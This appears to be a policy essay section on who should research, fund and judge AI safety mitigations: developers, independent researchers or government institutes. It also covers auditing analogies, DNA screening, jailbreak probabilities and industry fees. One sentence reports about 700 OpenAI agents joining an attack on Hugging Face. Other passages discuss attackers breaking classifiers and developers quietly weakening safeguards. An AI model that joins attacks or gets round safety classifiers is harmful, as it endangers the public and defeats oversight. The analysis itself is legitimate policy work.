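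Slow hiring is less of an obstacle than people often assume. Britain built a technical staff of more than 100 within about three years because its government wanted to and paid for them. Frazier points out that the United States limits federal hiring of foreigners, a handicap in a field that recruits worldwide. But CAISSI's troubles have more to do with money and directors being dismissed or leaving than with slow hiring.

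Dependence on developers is harder to overcome. A publicly funded institute that needs a company's goodwill to get access to its next model has much the same reason to be lenient as a private evaluator does. A legal right of access would remove that reason. UK AISI could use the right immediately because it already has the testers, but CAISI would gain little from it until Congress funded more staff.

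## Ways to divide the research between developers and outsiders

A legal right of access would let a public institute examine a closed model, but it would not settle who should choose and build the mitigations. The four main views are that this work should be led by developers, by independent bodies, by governments (at least for the gravest risks), or by each group in the area where it has an advantage. Few people hold any of these views without exceptions, and the large developers have argued both for leading the work themselves and for dividing it by advantage.

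### Building safety into the model

The case for developers is that they filter data and train refusals while they are making the model, so a researcher who arrives afterwards is too late to influence many of the choices that matter. OpenAI makes this argument in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, its statement on a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project. It says responsible development needs safety work "tightly integrated with model building and deployment". It adds that gradually releasing more capable models reveals problems early and shows which safeguards work in practice.

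Google DeepMind takes a similar view. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes the company's safety training as going "hand-in-hand with capability development".

Anthropic takes the argument furthest. In 2023, its *Core Views on AI Safety* called for a wide range of public and private actors to support safety research, but also claimed that effective research requires close contact with frontier systems. Anthropic (2026) repeats the latter claim. *The Checklist*, an essay on Anthropic's safety strategy, concludes that staying close to the frontier is perhaps the company's top priority for now, subject to demanding safety limits. The essay argues that if Anthropic missed a major advance, it would lose most of its chance to contribute.

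Critics of this strategy reply that a company that builds frontier models to study them also adds to the danger. The argument is also weaker because researchers can work with a model without owning it, as UK AISI did when it tested OpenAI's unreleased prototypes. The need for integration is a good reason for developers to install mitigations, but a weaker reason for them to choose which ones researchers study.

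Developers already influence that choice for outside researchers. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems from Anthropic's Alignment Science team, starts from the question of what research developers "will find useful" for making future systems safe. An outsider who follows the list is more likely to have the work adopted. But a developer's own team is less likely to think of research that would make its employer's whole approach obsolete.

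### Independent bodies and governments

People who want independent bodies to lead think developers' conflict of interest affects which research they choose to do as well as how they judge the results. Resolution's founders, for example, believe developers have narrowed safety research to too few approaches. An independent group can also work with every developer and publish a result that embarrasses all of them.

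An outside group's main weakness is that it can't put its ideas into a closed model. EleutherAI showed how to filter training data, but each developer decides whether to use the method. Publishing can also do harm. Guest and colleagues warn that some alignment findings speed up work on capabilities more than work on safeguards, and suggest sharing these only with groups that are trying to reduce risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. An outside group that followed this advice would lose some of its advantage over a secretive company.

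Those who want governments to take charge of the gravest risks mostly want them to test models and decide on their release, not to invent safeguards. Amodei holds a version of this view. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wants qualified third parties to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that failed, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.

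The biggest problem is speed. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and complains that political institutions move far more slowly. If an agency took a year to approve a classifier, attackers would already have had a year to study it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises a different objection, that governments will already have a lot of power over AI and shouldn't also hold all the power to audit it. It recommends that private auditors do the work while public authorities set and enforce the rules, as in many countries' systems for auditing company accounts. It also warns that without public oversight, private audits could become "compliance theater". This division of work seems a sensible way to check safeguards, but it doesn't settle who should pay for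 research that no company needs an auditor to approve.

### Comparative advantage

In its statement, OpenAI also argues for dividing the research. It says companies like itself should do the research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of compute, but that labs "do not retain a comparative advantage" in many other kinds of useful inquiry. OpenAI wants independent teams to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas, including some that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more capable models.

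In economics, a group has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do it than another group would, even if the other group is faster at it. Suppose a developer's team could build a classifier in six months or finish a theory project in ten, while an outside team would need 24 months for the classifier and 12 for the theory. The developer is faster at both. But in the time it would spend on the theory project, the developer could build about 1.7 classifiers, while the outsiders could build only half of one in the time they would spend, so the outsiders should do the theory.

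The developer controls one of these numbers, the time outsiders need to build a classifier. If it gave them enough access to build one in six months too, they would give up two classifiers for each theory project, and the best division would reverse. Research on frontier models is often difficult for independent researchers, as OpenAI says, partly because OpenAI and its competitors decide who may use their models. Google DeepMind's agreement with UK AISI shows that a developer can give outsiders more access. According to Isaac and Larter, the company will share proprietary models, data and ideas for joint research, including work on monitoring models' written reasoning.

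Google DeepMind has also turned to outsiders for research on multi-agent safety. Its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says that "no single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone" and announces up to $10 million for independent researchers from the company and several partners. The money is for realistic test environments, research on how groups of agents behave, the systems agents use to establish identity and reputation, and ways to monitor agents in use. It addresses a gap, since Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on multi-agent safety in their sample. A month after the announcement, however, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the best evidence on how they worked together is in OpenAI's records, which most applicants for such grants will never see.

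The sums are also small for such an important division of labour. OpenAI's grant would pay for about 22 people for one year at the $335,000 a year that Klyman and colleagues give for a company researcher.

### A framework for evaluations

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to divide safety work by its characteristics, but it covers evaluations rather than mitigations. It compares four arrangements for developing them.

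| Who develops the evaluation | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| a government institute alone | independence, security, access to secrets | expensive; does little to help other evaluators develop |
| an institute with hired experts | specialist skill, easier oversight, access to secrets | expensive; takes time to coordinate |
| outsiders with grants from an institute or company | freedom to experiment; several teams can check one another | less quality control and public accountability |
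| the AI company | expertise at a low cost | conflict of interest; less oversight |

The paper numbers eight criteria for choosing among these arrangements, though its abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk: how much specialist knowledge it requires, whether the work involves secrets, how urgent the evaluation is, and whether developers have a strong incentive to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skills it takes, and how easily someone else could check that it works.

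The criteria apply in two steps. The first is to find the actors capable of doing the work, which depends mainly on their skills, money, security clearance and access. The second is to determine which of them would be fastest and which are independent enough, given how important it is to prevent the harm. If the fastest actor has a conflict of interest, the choice depends on whether, and how soon, a public body would notice a faulty evaluation.

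Two of the paper's examples concern biological weapons. An evaluation of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon may require classified information and extensive access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues assign it to a government institute. A study of whether a model helps people use public information needs biologists but probably no classified information. They recommend that public bodies fund several outside teams for this work and perhaps also require companies to develop evaluations that others can verify. The recommendation is reasonable, although two of the paper's 15 authors worked at Apollo Research and SecureBio, the kind of organization these grants would support.

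### Evidence from nine other industries

The second step builds on *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares nine auditing regimes, mainly American. These include regimes for civil aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, approval of medical software and radio devices, and checks on public companies' annual reports.

Stein and colleagues divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. They then ranked the industries by how "critical" their audits were, based on uncertainty about the risk, potential harm to third parties, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies generally did more of the auditing where these factors were high and a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three tasks. In radio device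 security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

On this basis, the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in testing an AI model's inner workings when the risk is critical. Private firms under public oversight could audit companies' governance and security and run many of the black-box tests. The public bodies might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. UK AISI is partway to that size, but the American institute's $10 million a year is far too little to pay for that many.

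The nine cases are weaker support for this advice than they seem. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their paper describes existing arrangements without measuring whether they work. Governments may audit aircraft closely because crashes frighten voters, not because officials are better at it. The paper also uses some crude measurements, such as estimating uncertainty about a risk partly from the length of the relevant technical standards.

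### From evaluations to mitigations

Most of the criteria also apply to mitigations. Building a probe requires access to the model's activations, as testing for hidden abilities may, and building a nuclear classifier requires secret knowledge. But an evaluator can finish a test and hand it over, whereas a classifier has to run on every conversation, and someone has to repair it whenever attackers get around it. The first step therefore needs another criterion, which is who can install and maintain the mitigation. For a closed model, that is always the developer.

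A developer's conflict of interest also does less damage when the developer builds a safeguard than when it tests one, provided that skilled outsiders have access to the safeguard. Outsiders can expose a weak classifier by attacking it, but if a developer designs an easy test, the model passes and nothing looks wrong. Attacks can't expose bias in a developer's choice of what not to build, so the research agenda needs some outside funding even where the developer does most of the work.

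Mitigations also affect the product in a way evaluations don't. A classifier, for example, uses compute and sometimes blocks harmless requests, so a developer may weaken an outsider's design before installing it. Whoever judges the mitigation therefore has to test the installed version.

### Four cases

When installation is added to the criteria, who should lead the research depends on the mitigation. Thurnherr and colleagues don't discuss these four cases, so the answers are a matter of judgement.

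| Mitigation | Who should lead | Who should pay | Who should judge whether it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| misuse classifiers for a closed model | the developer | the developer | a government institute, for the most dangerous capabilities |
| safeguards for open-weight models | universities and nonprofits | public funds and foundations, with fees from companies that release weights | a public body, before release |
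| alignment theory | independent researchers | public funds and foundations, with company donations that carry no influence | other theorists for the proofs; outside evaluators for whether they apply to a real model |
| screening of DNA orders | a public biosecurity agency, working with nonprofits | the government for research; DNA companies for daily screening | a regulator that places test orders |

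The developer should lead on classifiers because only it can install and repair them. It has some reason to make them too permissive, but this risk is tolerable as long as an outside institute can attack the finished system and require changes. If the institute lost its access, or if safeguards became so strong that testers could no longer tell a good one from a slightly worse one, a developer could weaken its classifier without anyone noticing. A public body should then write the list of what classifiers must block and build a reference version for comparison.

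Outsiders already lead much of the published work on open-weight safeguards. A company can't recall weights once it releases them, so someone has to judge beforehand whether the model is safe to release. Thurnherr and colleagues add that testers need as much access to such a model as the people who might misuse it will have, including the ability to fine-tune it. Even then, a public body in one country couldn't do anything about a model released in another.

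This answer depends on whether results from small models hold for large ones. At $2.50 per chip-hour, training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost roughly $34,000 to $67,000. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations, about 500 times as many, would cost $17 million to $34 million. A fair test needs both a filtered and an unfiltered version, and the pair could cost more than the Alignment Project's entire £27 million. If filtering has to be tested at that scale, the companies that train large open models should lead, and outsiders should check their data and results.

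Alignment theory needs little equipment. The Alignment Project typically gives each project £50,000 to £1 million, in subjects from cryptography to game theory. A conflict of interest matters less here because any competent mathematician can check a proof. OpenAI says its grant funds additional projects that reviewers had already vetted and doesn't influence the selection, which is how company donations should work.

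Theory also fits Guest and colleagues' proposal that public funders favour alignment work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness, since companies are least likely to pay for it. But if Anthropic is right that researchers need close contact with frontier systems, theorists working alone may prove things about models that nobody builds. The lead should then move to joint teams with access to a developer's newest models. It might also move if AI agents came to do most of the proofs and developers kept the best agents for themselves.

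DNA screening requires no access to a closed model. The Google DeepMind paper *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) argues that tests of a model's abilities aren't enough to establish its risk, because harm also depends on who uses the model and in what circumstances. Screening changes those circumstances. A DNA company that screens carefully bears the cost and may lose customers to one that doesn't, so a government has to require all of them to screen. A regulator can check compliance by placing disguised orders for harmless fragments of dangerous sequences.

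AI developers would need a larger role if their models could design dangerous DNA sequences unlike any that screening programs recognize. The people who maintain those programs would have to know what the newest models can design before the public can use those models. Screening DNA orders would also matter less if buyers could easily make DNA on their own machines.

### Duplicated effort

Dividing the work this way still leaves several developers building similar classifiers. This duplication wastes money and may not make the public safer, because an attacker only needs to break one classifier. Suppose five developers each have a classifier with a 5% chance of a serious jailbreak in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% if all five shared one equally good classifier.

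The comparison makes the shared classifier look better than it is, because more people would try to break it, and anyone who succeeded could misuse all five models. The comparison still suggests that developers should share more of their designs and lists of known attacks than they do, as Anthropic planned to do with its nuclear classifier.

Duplication is much more valuable in testing safeguards than in building them. If each of three independent teams has a 50% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 87.5%. A funder who wants to avoid waste should therefore cut a second project to build a safeguard before cutting a second attempt to break one.

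### Gaps between the parties

Dividing the work can also leave nobody responsible for the total risk. Suppose that a developer's classifier stops 99% of 1,000 attempts to get help with a pathogen, and DNA companies' screening stops 90% of the rest, so that one attempt succeeds. If the developer relies on the screening and loosens its classifier to let 5% through, while the DNA companies rely on the classifier and loosen their screening to stop only 80%, ten attempts succeed.

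Leaving everything to the developer wouldn't solve this problem, because the developer doesn't control the DNA companies. One public body would have to add up the risks and set a minimum for each party. A developer's safety case should also list the outside defences it relies on, so that the developer has to reconsider the case if one of them weakens.

### Who bears the cost

The strongest argument against funding outside work with donations and taxes is that it can save developers money they should have spent themselves. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge an argument that AI companies should pay most of the cost of evaluations because they gain the most from advanced AI, but warn against concluding that the companies should also conduct them.

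A compulsory fee would make developers help pay for mitigation research that outsiders carry out. Stein and colleagues recommend funding AI safety institutes and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees, and the same mix could work for mitigation research. If outsiders do work that saves a developer 30, a fee of 30 cancels the saving. In practice nobody would know the saving exactly, so the fee would have to depend on something easier to measure, such as the compute a developer uses for training.

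Under a fee of that kind, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. Lower fees for developers whose safeguards pass outside tests would help but would also give developers another reason to press for easy tests. Unlike a voluntary grant, a fee set by law would continue when a developer changed its priorities. The fee shouldn't replace liability, because a developer that could pay it and owe nothing after an accident would have less reason to prevent one.
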